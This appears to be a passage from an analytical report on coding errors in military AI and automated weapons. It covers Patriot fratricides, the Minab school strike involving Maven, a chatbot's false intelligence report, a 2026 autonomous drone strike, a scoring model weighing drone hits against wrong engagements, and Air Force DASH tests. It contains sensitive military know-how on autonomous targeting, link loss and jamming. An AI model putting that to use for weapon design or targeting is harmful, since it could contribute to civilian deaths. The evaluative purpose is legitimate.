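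Patriot's computer classified objects partly by how they flew. *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, a thread on a pilots' forum, reproduces a passage from the British board of inquiry's report saying that the criteria covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and that the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. A forum copy is weak evidence by itself, but Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that wide classification criteria, the failed IFF and insufficiently robust rules of engagement had all contributed. The software therefore seems to have applied its criteria as written. Narrower criteria would have spared the Tornado but could have missed an unexpected type of missile.

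The mode is harder to establish. FlightGlobal wrote that the battery was in "autonomous mode", and Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributory factors. But FlightGlobal connects the mode with the battery's communications equipment, so the phrase probably means the battery was working without its link to headquarters. In the ministry's account, the crew launched the missile, which suggests approval mode. But Hawley writes that batteries could "remain" in automatic mode afterwards, which suggests they were already using it. A coder who took "autonomous" to describe the firing mode would record a machine acting alone, although the crew had about a minute to decide.

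The date is uncertain too. Caplin gave 22 March and FlightGlobal 23 March, perhaps because a shootdown around midnight falls on different dates in London and Kuwait. Investigators who searched the radio logs for only one date could miss the event.

A precaution adopted after the Tornado was shot down contributed to the loss of the F-18. Commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F-18. Hawley thinks the director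 either didn't know the system was in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight and says the crews did what they had been trained to do. The Army had reduced its crews' training and experience after 1991, and the board also criticised the emphasis on "rote drills". Hawley has a stake here, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. But *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, also reports that people knew of the problems. It cites a Pentagon advisory panel that found in 2005 that Patriot's IFF performed poorly and had already done so in exercises. Testers had also discovered that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault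 or taught operators about it.

| Field | Tornado | F-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Approval or supervised (unknown); no link to headquarters (suspected) | Automatic, with launchers on standby; supervised in effect once they were ready |
| Outcome | Wrong engagement | Wrong engagement |
| Place | Sensing (no IFF reply), perception (aircraft classified as a missile), approval or supervision | Sensing (false track), tasking (order with an unintended effect), supervision (no abort), execution (seeker locked on to an aircraft) |
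| Cause | Broad criteria and weak rules of engagement (established); IFF power failure (suspected); training (established) | Mode confusion, all-or-nothing automatic mode and training (established); nearby radars interfering with each other (suspected) |
| Known beforehand | Risk of misclassification: yes. IFF failure on this aircraft: no | Dangers of automatic mode: yes. Effect of the order: apparently not to the director |
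| Severity | Grade 3; two killed | Grade 3; one killed |
| Certainty | High for the misclassification, low for the mode | High for the sequence, moderate for why the director gave the order |

Sources differ on the number of errors involving Patriot. Hawley gives two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, while Ding gives three friendly-fire incidents in 12. In Ding's extra case, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him. That incident should also be recorded, but it should not raise Patriot's rate of wrong engagements, because the Patriot didn't fire.

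### Testing the label "human error"

The proposed reprimand would have treated the F-18 case mainly as "human error". Ding argues that this label often hides decisions made years earlier, when the military ordered the software. The US military has typically bought software by the waterfall method, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it only near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Operators can then receive a system with confusing screens and with faults that nobody found or that people found too late to fix.

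A Patriot failure in 1991 shows how little contact there could be between users and developers. A Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error had caused the failure by making Patriot's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for that long without restarting it.

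Ding places some of the blame for the USS Vincennes incident on the display rather than the crew. The Navy's inquiry found that the Aegis system had correct data showing that the Iranian airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Aegis had no indicator for the rate of altitude change, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer, RCA, says he had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s. The inquiry's 153-page report mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

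Another possible explanation is that Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to an American aircraft that was landing. Anyone who looked up the old number would have received the altitude of the descending American aircraft instead of the airliner's. Either explanation would justify "display" in the place field, but this one would call for a warning that a track number has changed, while the other would call for a new indicator.

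The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker in 2017, and ten sailors died. The Navy initially blamed the crew. Civilian investigators later concluded that the touch-screen controls had made the operators' errors more likely. The controls were confusing because of the procurement process, in which the people modernising the system did not consult the Navy's specialists in designing equipment for human use. But procurement can't explain why the crew were exhausted. They were also poorly trained, and the commander had switched to a backup mode that removed some safeguards.

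Official inquiries rarely look as far back as procurement. Ding suggests this is because military operators usually staff them and want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. Investigators who examine only the last few minutes before an error will miss the people who made earlier decisions.

Ding's evidence explains individual accidents better than it measures the danger of the waterfall method. If the military typically buys software this way, systems that never had such an accident were developed the same way. As a contrast, he describes an Air Force planning tool that was developed with constant feedback from users and helped schedule the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. When the tool had trouble handling the number of flights, programmers fixed it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single operation and that its consequences differed from those of a weapon's failure.

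A coder can test the label "human error" by asking whether a different design, feasible at the time, would probably have prevented the mistake. In the F-18 case, a prominent display of each battery's mode at the command post might have stopped the director from giving the order, so the interface is a suspected cause. But commanders had invented the standby procedure only days earlier, during the war, so the designers could hardly have tested it. The coder still records the director's mistaken belief on the form, along with the design and the commanders' improvised rule.

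### The Zaporizhzhia drone, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded by a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had chosen its own target. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts considered these the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

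Some claims in that account have more evidence behind them than others. The best-supported is that nobody could control the drone after launch. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. A drone that cannot receive commands is in autonomous mode, even if its makers call it something else.

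The software on the drones' Nvidia minicomputers could probably recognise targets. According to Ukrainian experts, its code showed which kinds of target it had been trained to attack. But investigators also found terrain images used to keep the drone on a programmed course. A drone that flies to a fixed point by comparing the ground with stored images doesn't need an antenna either, and it doesn't have to choose a target when it arrives.

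The claim that this drone picked its target by recognition is therefore an inference from what it could do. In the experts' reconstruction, an operator sends the drone to a place such as a petrol station, and the software then picks a target there, such as a propane tank. No published flight log confirms that this happened on 6 July. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones that had failed to explode, but the wreckage of the one that killed three people does not appear in the article. The officials also represent one side in the war. Their evidence could be sound, but to check it, outsiders would need the log, the code and a record of which drone each came from.

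The deaths could have happened without a recognition error. If Russian operators sent the drone to a petrol station and it correctly recognised the propane tanks, the recognition model worked as they intended. The decision to attack the station would then be the main cause, and a more accurate model might have killed more people. There may also have been an error at another stage. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reported that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded before reaching its target. It may have failed to detect the building, misjudged its own path, or turned too late because of wind or a mechanical fault.

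Investigators could narrow this down by running the recovered code on images of the approach to the station. If the code marked the propane tanks and ignored the people, misrecognition would become less likely. If it marked the building as a target, the crash into the building might have been an attack. The test would be valid only if the recovered code were the same version used on the 6 July flight.

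| Field | Coding | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Autonomous after launch | Established if the fatal drone matched the wreckage shown to reporters; otherwise suspected |
| Outcome | Wrong engagement, if the station had no military use | Suspected; no published account mentions a military use |
| Place | Tasking (choice of the station); perception, reasoning or execution (the building) | Suspected |
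| Cause | An order to attack a civilian site; failure to avoid an obstacle; recognition error | The first two suspected, the third unknown |
| Severity | Grade 3; three killed | Established |

There is moderate certainty that no person could intervene and low certainty about what the software recognised. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones over the city since May, so other wrecks may provide better evidence than this one.

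### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, a US intelligence report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported the incident in September, citing people familiar with it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Keating thought outsiders could not establish a connection between this false report and automation bias.

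Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest to a chatbot, which combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel prepared to board, and aircraft were already in the air.

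The second use of AI, to reformat the answer as a standard report, may have mattered as much as the first. Readers can recognize a chatbot's answer on a screen, but the same claim in a report looks like the work of an analyst who has weighed the evidence, and military readers are used to treating such reports as reliable. The reformatting could have misled them just by leaving out how the claim had arisen, without changing the claim. If other offices then quoted the report, a commander could have taken several documents for separate confirmation when all depended on one answer.

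Shortly before the operation was due, officials checked the report more closely and found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong. They stopped the operation. The published accounts do not explain what prompted the check. The reason matters because a rule that someone must trace the evidence before any boarding could catch the next false report, while one officer's chance suspicion might not.

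In CNN's account, the US military planned to board the ship, while Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes a near-attack. Coders should record the planned boarding and put the possible fighting under severity. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A source called the report "entirely false", but the public has no reference standard for checking that claim.

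| Field | Coding | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Approval; people decided whether to board | Suspected |
| Outcome | Wrong engagement, a boarding that a late human check stopped | Suspected; the actual cargo is unknown |
| Place | Chatbot's perception or reasoning, not separable; the analyst's approval; display (report format) | Suspected |
| Cause | False AI output; inadequate checking by the analyst; no mark showing that AI had produced the claim | The first two suspected, the third probable from the reported sequence |
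| Severity | Grade 3; nobody hurt | Suspected |

There is moderate certainty about the sequence of events, because four sources described the preparations to CNN, but low certainty about why the chatbot made its mistake. It might have misread the manifest, relied on a bad public source or falsely connected two true facts. Investigators would need the saved question, documents and answer to tell which of these happened.

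There may also be a cause at a higher level than the analyst. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports experts' complaint that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards and have no common standard for checking the output. One practical remedy would be to require every intelligence report to identify each claim that came from AI and link it to the original documents. A reader who clicked on "nuclear components" and found an ordinary line in a cargo manifest could then object before any aircraft took off.

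### The school at Minab, 28 February 2026

Two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on the first day of the war. The fullest public account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but by late September the Pentagon had not published its report or publicly accepted responsibility.

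The published death tolls differ. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168 dead in March. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed. The first two totals are minimums, so both can be true. Coders should enter each figure with its source and date instead of averaging them.

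Many articles describe the investigation, but not all of them are independent evidence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) summarise a Bloomberg report that closely matches the Los Angeles Times account, including the same quotation from Palantir. These accounts therefore count as one line of evidence about what the investigators found.

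#### Stale data

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show new walls and separate entrances, apparently finished by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. According to Bloomberg, an American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

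The wrong label existed before any AI ranked the site, and it could have misled a planner working with paper files. A better recognition model would not have helped if the software took the label from the database and never compared it with a recent image. The analyst's note means that somebody knew about the fault, though not necessarily anyone choosing targets in 2026.

#### Human decisions

The officials described several decisions that made it harder to catch the mistake. The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left less time to check each one. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. At Central Command, which ran the attack, the team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from these units reviewed the school site. Such reviews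 had become routine but were not compulsory.

The officials did not claim that a review would have saved the school, and the Los Angeles Times calls this unclear, so the staff cuts are only a suspected cause. Investigators could test this suspicion by giving former team members the old target file, mixed with files on genuine military sites, and counting how many ask for a new satellite image.

#### The part played by Maven

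Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps commanders choose and coordinate targets. Planners entered the wrongly labelled site into it with other possible targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes, where it used to take staff hours. The New Indian Express notes that nothing published so far proves that software selected the school for attack by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people keep the final authority over what to strike.

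Some personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials, who could not say why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements could be true. If Maven had a function for checking stale data and it failed, that was a machine error. If it had no such function, personnel relied on a check that did not exist. The second explanation is more likely, because Palantir added such a check afterwards, but outsiders have not seen what Maven's users were told or what appeared on their screens.

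Maven may also have contributed without making any error. Staff who spend hours preparing a list have time to question why a building listed as a barracks has a playground, and a tool that shortens the job to minutes leaves them less time to do so. No one knows whether staff using the older method would have noticed.

The new functions re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would rule the target out and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. An unnamed person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but commanders can conclude little from it without knowing how many anomalies the functions missed and how many false alarms they raised. Testers could measure both by planting outdated records among current ones. They should include a case where the only warning is in an unconnected system, as the 2019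 note was, because a check that reads only the main database would miss it. They should also find out whether staff examine targets less carefully once they know that the software examines them too.

| Field | Coding | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Approval | Established that people had final authority; unknown how carefully they used it |
| Outcome | Wrong engagement | Established that missiles hit a school; American responsibility rests on officials' accounts and the UN inquiry |
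| Place | Reasoning (false entry in the targeting data), then approval | Suspected |
| Cause | Outdated classification, known to one analyst; compressed planning; no civilian-harm review; over-reliance on Maven | The first well supported by satellite images and officials; the others suspected |
| Severity | Grade 3; more than 150 killed | Established as a minimum |

There is high certainty that the targeting data were wrong, but low certainty about how much Maven contributed. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. This judgement concerns a legal duty that applies whether or not planners use Maven.

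### Missing records of AI use

In March, lawmakers asked whether the military had used Maven in the Minab strike, and Livingstone reported that they had received no answer. The Pentagon has said publicly only that the incident is under investigation. It has not said that AI contributed, or that AI's contribution is impossible to determine. President Trump came closest to saying the latter in July, when he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. He was talking about the strike as a whole, and his remark is hard to reconcile with the detailed reconstruction that Pentagon officials later described. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying CNN, reported that the military had also delayed a separate intelligence review. The longer such reviews are delayed, the more likely it is that someone has updated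 the software or deleted the screen recordings.

The entry "AI was involved" is too broad, because the software may have found the target, moved it up a list, summarised the evidence or only displayed a map. If nearly all American targeting uses Maven, nearly all American targeting errors will involve it, whether or not it caused them. Suppose staff process 1,000 targets with Maven and make ten errors, then process 20 without it and make one. Maven was involved in ten of the 11 errors, or 91%, but the error rate was 1% with it and 5% without it. Even those rates could mislead if staff kept the hardest targets out of the system. Investigators can't calculate either rate if they record AI use only after disasters.

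A military can avoid this by keeping a short record for every target, including those that staff reject or attack correctly. Each record would contain the software version, what the software contributed, the age of the underlying data, what the user saw, and which original documents the user opened before approving. With such a record for Minab, investigators would know whether anyone had looked at a satellite image taken after 2017.

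## Judging combat effectiveness from classified errors

A commander with a full record of a weapon's errors still has to decide whether the weapon is worth using. People often judge this by the hit rate, the share of attacks that hit their intended targets. Combat effectiveness is harder to measure. It is how much a weapon helps a force reach its objectives, after allowing for the harm and expense it causes. Two weapons with the same hit rate can differ greatly in combat effectiveness.

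Each wrong engagement by the armoured-vehicle drone uses up a drone that could have destroyed a tank. The launch may also reveal the crew's position. The explosion may kill a farmer or friendly soldiers, and an attack on a neutral country's ship or troops could bring that country into the war. Missed engagements also lead to deaths, because a tank that escapes can go on shelling a trench. Delay can lead to deaths even if the drone then hits the tank. If the tank fires four shells a minute, it can fire two more while an operator takes 30 seconds to check the picture.

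In the earlier example with 1,000 objects, the machine alone made 90 hits and 45 wrong engagements, the careful team 81 and 9, and the hurried team 81 and 36. The machine alone made the most hits but used 135 drones, while the careful team used 90. With the remaining 45 drones, the careful team could search another 500 objects and finish with about 120 hits. A force short of drones would therefore prefer the careful team even if wrong engagements did no harm.

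### Putting a price on wrong engagements

One way to compare the three results is to value a hit at 1 and a wrong engagement at −c, where c is the number of hits needed to make up for one wrong engagement.

| | Score | c = 0 | c = 0.25 | c = 1 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 90 − 45c | 90 | 78.75 | 45 | −135 |
| Careful team | 81 − 9c | 81 | 78.75 | 72 | 36 |
| Hurried team | 81 − 36c | 81 | 72 | 45 | −99 |

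Both operators give up 9 hits, but the careful operator prevents 36 wrong engagements and the hurried operator prevents only 9. The careful team therefore beats the machine when c is more than 9/36, or 0.25, while the hurried team does so only when c is more than 1.

Keeping the drones on the ground scores zero, and sometimes that is the best choice. The machine alone scores below zero when c exceeds 2, the hurried team when it exceeds 2.25, and the careful team when it exceeds 9. In the quiet sector, where the careful team averages 8.1 hits and 9.9 wrong engagements, its score is negative once c exceeds about 0.82. The careful team is still better than the machine there, but a commander who counts one wrong engagement as cancelling one hit (c = 1) should use neither.

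The formula includes the lost hit when a tank is missed, but not the harm done by the shells the tank goes on to fire. If that further harm is m for each missed engagement, the break-even points rise to 0.25 × (1 + m) for the careful team and 1 + m for the hurried one. When a missed tank does as much harm as a hit does good, m is 1, and the careful team beats the machine only if c is more than 0.5.

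The comparison also depends on the machine's detection threshold. With the much higher threshold from the earlier example, the machine alone would make 73 hits and 9 wrong engagements, and at c = 1 its score would rise from 45 to 64. The careful team would still score higher, at 72, but by much less. For a fair comparison, an evaluator should set the threshold that suits the chosen c before judging how much the operator adds.

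A single value of c can mislead when wrong engagements differ in severity. Suppose 30 of the machine's 45 were attacks on burnt-out wrecks, with a penalty of 0.1 each, and 15 were attacks on tractors with drivers, with a penalty of 5 each. The average penalty is about 1.73. The careful operator lets through only 2 of the 30 attacks on wrecks but 7 of the 15 on tractors. Applying the average to both kinds gives the careful team a score of about 65. Applying the separate penalties gives it 46, because most of its remaining errors are the serious kind. The severity grades on the coding form let evaluators separate the two kinds before they calculate anything.

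### When the link fails

The careful team's score assumes that the operator can always reach the drone. Suppose instead that the drone holds its fire whenever it loses its link. If the link works for a share p of the encounters, the careful team does better than the machine alone when

p × (81 − 9c) > 90 − 45c

With c at 1, the team outscores the machine alone when 72p > 45, so the link must work more than 62.5% of the time. With c at 0.5, the link must work about 88% of the time. With c at 2 or more, the team scores higher however rarely the link works, because the machine alone no longer has a positive score. Raising the machine's threshold would increase its score at c = 1 to 64, and the link would then have to work 89% of the time.

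This calculation assumes that the link fails at random, but an enemy will jam it where the tanks are. Suppose the link works 80% of the time, but half the tanks appear while it is down. The team would make 40.5 hits and about 7.2 wrong engagements, a score of 33 at c = 1. This is below the machine's 45, although 80% is well above the break-even point. Evaluators should record the state of the link at each encounter with a target, because its average availability over a whole flight may be much higher than its availability when targets appear.

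Demonstrations of drones that can attack without a radio link to an operator rarely provide these figures. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a Swedish test in January 2026. The drone found several objects on a snowy range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. The link stayed up throughout, and the standby pilot never had to intervene. The test is evidence that software on a small drone can carry out the whole sequence, but one correct attack is compatible with almost any error rate. TechRadar calls such a drone "essentially immune to jamming", which is true only for jamming of the operator's radio link. A drone that navigates by satellite could still lose its position if the satellite signal were jammed.

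### Replacing the price with a limit

An obvious objection to the formula is that civilian deaths shouldn't be measured in tanks. If c is 5 for a farmer's death, six destroyed tanks more than offset one death, and sixty more than offset ten. The law of war does weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, but separately for each attack, so a unit can't justify attacking a tractor today by pointing to the tanks it destroyed last week.

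The trade-off remains even if a commander refuses to give c a value. When the link works and drones are plentiful, a commander who chooses the machine alone over the careful team is acting as if c were below 0.25. Calculating that figure makes the choice easier to challenge, even for people who would never use it to decide.

A limit on wrong engagements removes the need to weigh them against hits. If political leaders allow at most 10 wrong engagements per 1,000 objects, only the careful team passes, with 9. The machine alone has 45 and fails despite its extra hits. With the higher threshold it would pass too, and evaluators could then compare the team's 81 hits with the machine's 73.

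The careful team's pass is uncertain because the test included only 45 false nominations. The confidence interval for the catch rate allowed for between 5 and 15 wrong engagements. If the operator's observed catch rate stayed at 80%, testers would need more than 1,300 false nominations to bring the whole interval within the limit. A team with a higher catch rate could show that it met the limit in far fewer trials.

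A limit's unit matters as much as its value. In the quiet sector, the careful team averages 9.9 wrong engagements per 1,000 objects and passes, even though more than half of its attacks are wrong. A second limit, on the share of attacks that may be wrong, would prevent such a team from passing. A rate per 1,000 objects also does not cap the total number of wrong engagements. A hundred drones that each examine 1,000 objects a week could stay within the limit and still make 900 wrong engagements every week.

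A limit on wrong engagements also restricts what the drone may do when its link fails. A commander might want to use the careful team while the link works and the machine alone when it doesn't. At c = 1, this mixture scores higher under the formula than either option alone, because the machine adds 45 when the link is down and the team could add nothing. But the mixture stays within a limit of 10 wrong engagements per 1,000 objects only if the link works in more than 97% of encounters, so the limit nearly always rules it out.

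Both methods leave some judgements to people outside the test team. If errors are weighted, somebody has to decide how heavily to count an attack on a friendly soldier, a farmer or a burnt-out wreck, and how to weight a small chance of a wider war. If errors are limited, somebody has to choose the number, its unit, and whether attacks on wrecks count. These decisions are political, even when an evaluator sets c = 1 only because it is a round number. Lawyers still have to judge individual attacks, because a limit of 10 does not permit 10 careless attacks.

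### Speed and validity in the DASH experiments

AI's effects on the speed and quality of military decisions are easier to measure than its effects on a battle. In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams had about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons. The Air Force compared results in simulated combat with and without the tools.

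| Experiment | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible against an object or unit | Decisions seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions; machine errors "on par" with human error |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Recommendations in under ten seconds | Accuracy "on par" with people; some plans unworkable |
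| DASH 3, September 2025 | Produce whole plans | Under a minute, against about 19 for people | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three combined | One officer's estimate: five or six tasks in the time of one | No percentage published |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the official account of DASH 1, in which battle managers worked through one scenario without the new software and then a similar one with it. Because they always used the software second, some of the improvement may have come from practice. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the "valid solutions" ranged from striking an enemy target to refuelling friendly aircraft, so three times as many solutions doesn't mean three times as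 many good attacks.

In DASH 2, software wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to write three. Breaking Defense calculated that the software was about 400 times as fast per plan. But Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, said the mistakes in the unworkable plans were subtle. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. A planner who sees only "weapon A, target B" could easily approve such a plan.

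Checking the plans greatly reduces the team's speed advantage. If an expert spends one minute checking each of the ten plans, the team takes just over one minute per plan, while people working alone took more than five. The advantage falls from 400 times to about five times, which is still large but depends almost entirely on how fast the expert can check.

The official account is more positive. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software matched human accuracy, and that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, far more than anyone could check. It also gives an estimate, not a trial result, that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised validity from 70% to more than 90%. Claude and the official account can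 both be right if people made unworkable plans about as often as the software did.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in DASH 3, 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans people made. This compares the best of seven teams' tools with people in general. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

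Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave Breaking Defense other reasons for caution (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). The organisers deliberately gave the crews problems outside their normal training, including some in space and cyber warfare, and replaced the data they knew with unclassified data. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Both people and software received about 20 pages of background, but the developers of the winning tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so their software could use them. In a war, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed, and the reported planning time doesn't appear to include it. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

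The 97% also doesn't show that developers fixed the cloud problem from DASH 2. Henley explains that the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff announced effects such as closed airfields themselves. A tool could therefore have scored well in DASH 3 and still have chosen an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

None of the official accounts of the first three experiments identifies the judges of validity, lists their criteria, or states whether they knew which plans came from software. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that in MASH, which combined tools for the three earlier tasks, operators served as "expert evaluators" who looked for faults in the software's logic. They gave their feedback to developers sitting directly behind them. This arrangement helps improve the software but is a poor way to grade it independently. DefenseScoop's *Air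 Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis of the MASH data was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that software measured each run of the latest DASH experiment in real time, but it gives no figures for speed or validity.

Without the scoring rules, the rise from 70% to 97% can't be taken as progress. The 70% was for choosing weapons and the 97% for whole plans, and "valid" may have meant something different each time. The Air Force could settle this with a fairly small test in which two experienced planners judge a shuffled set of human and AI plans, all in the same format, against written criteria. The planners should also grade how bad each invalid plan is, because a plan that wastes fuel and one that is likely to kill the crew by sending aircraft through friendly artillery fire would both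 count as invalid.

Even a perfect validity score would not measure combat effectiveness, because a plan counts as workable if the aircraft can reach the target and the weapon can destroy it, whatever the target is. The strike on the school at Minab was workable in this sense, although the targeting data were wrong.

### Hit rates claimed for AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The best-known figures from actual combat come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Its report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* states that autonomous navigation raises the "target engagement success rate" of Ukrainian drones from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the equipment. Breaking Defense (2025) and The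 Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* repeat the claim but attribute it to CSIS, so neither independently confirms it.

Some improvement is very plausible, since a drone with terminal guidance can lose its link near the end of the flight and still hit its target. CSIS reports that the range at which software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, so the drone can take over before it reaches the worst of the jamming. But a vehicle 1 kilometre away is small on the screen, so an operator locking on from that distance may find it harder to tell a tank from a tractor.

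The size of the improvement is less certain. CSIS describes it as "three to four times", but going from 10–20% to 70–80% multiplies the hit rate by between 3.5 and 8. The report also says that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. This roughly fits the hit rates, since a drone that hits 12% of the time needs about eight attempts on average, and one that hits 75% of the time needs between one and two. But both figures may come from the same people's impressions, so their agreement may add little evidence.

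In its key findings, CSIS doesn't define the denominator of the success rate. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones. Jamming brings down 20 on the way, 10 find nothing to attack, and the other 70 lock on to a target. If 52 of them hit it, the success rate could correctly be given as 52% of launches, 65% of drones that arrived, or 74% of those that locked on. If someone compares hits per lock-on for guided drones with hits per launch for hand-flown ones, much of the apparent improvement will come from the change of denominator.

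The definition of success is also loose. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", not at a specific point on the target. A small warhead that lands three metres from a tank may leave it able to fight, so some strikes counted as successes may not have destroyed anything.

These rates probably don't count wrong engagements separately. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, a speaker explains that the software helps operators recognise objects and lock on to a target, so the drone attacks what a person has chosen. If the operator marks a tractor and the drone hits it, a rate based on drones reaching their marked targets would count the hit as a success. Such a rate measures the execution stage well but gives almost no information about whether the operator chose the right target.

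A hit rate also doesn't show what happened in the misses. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a US research group, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. This counts as one miss in a hit rate, but the coding form records both a missed engagement of the vehicle and a wrong engagement of the debris. It would have been a grade 3 error if people could have been sheltering in the debris. The software may have lost track of the vehicle or confused the two objects, but the footage alone isn't enough to tell which.

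Suppose two units each hit valid targets with 75 of 100 drones, so both can report a hit rate of 75%. The first unit's other 25 drones fall in empty fields, while the second unit's hit civilian cars. If each valid hit adds one point and each civilian car hit subtracts c points, the first unit scores 75. The second scores 50 at c = 1 and −50 at c = 5.

Ukrainian units could get better evidence from their ordinary missions. Crews could draw lots before each flight to decide whether the drone carries the guidance module, which would prevent the best crews from getting all the modules. They would log every launch, including drones lost on the way, and film the result from a second drone where possible. Someone who works for neither the unit nor the manufacturer would classify each outcome. After a few hundred flights, they would know how many more valid targets drones hit per launch with the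 module and, if the second drone's footage were good enough, whether the module also leads to more attacks on the wrong targets.

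## Choosing and revising the level of autonomy

From a trial like that, a commander would learn how often guided drones hit valid targets, but not whether the drones should wait for a person before they attack. The answer can differ between two valleys on the same day, if one is empty and the other is full of refugees. Permission to attack without a person should therefore be given for one task in one set of conditions, such as attacking armoured vehicles on open ground in daylight, rather than for the drone as a whole.

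### A decision procedure

1. List the errors that matter for this task, with their severity grades.
2. Compare the machine with people doing the same task, one kind of error at a time.
3. Measure which of the machine's errors an operator catches in the time available.
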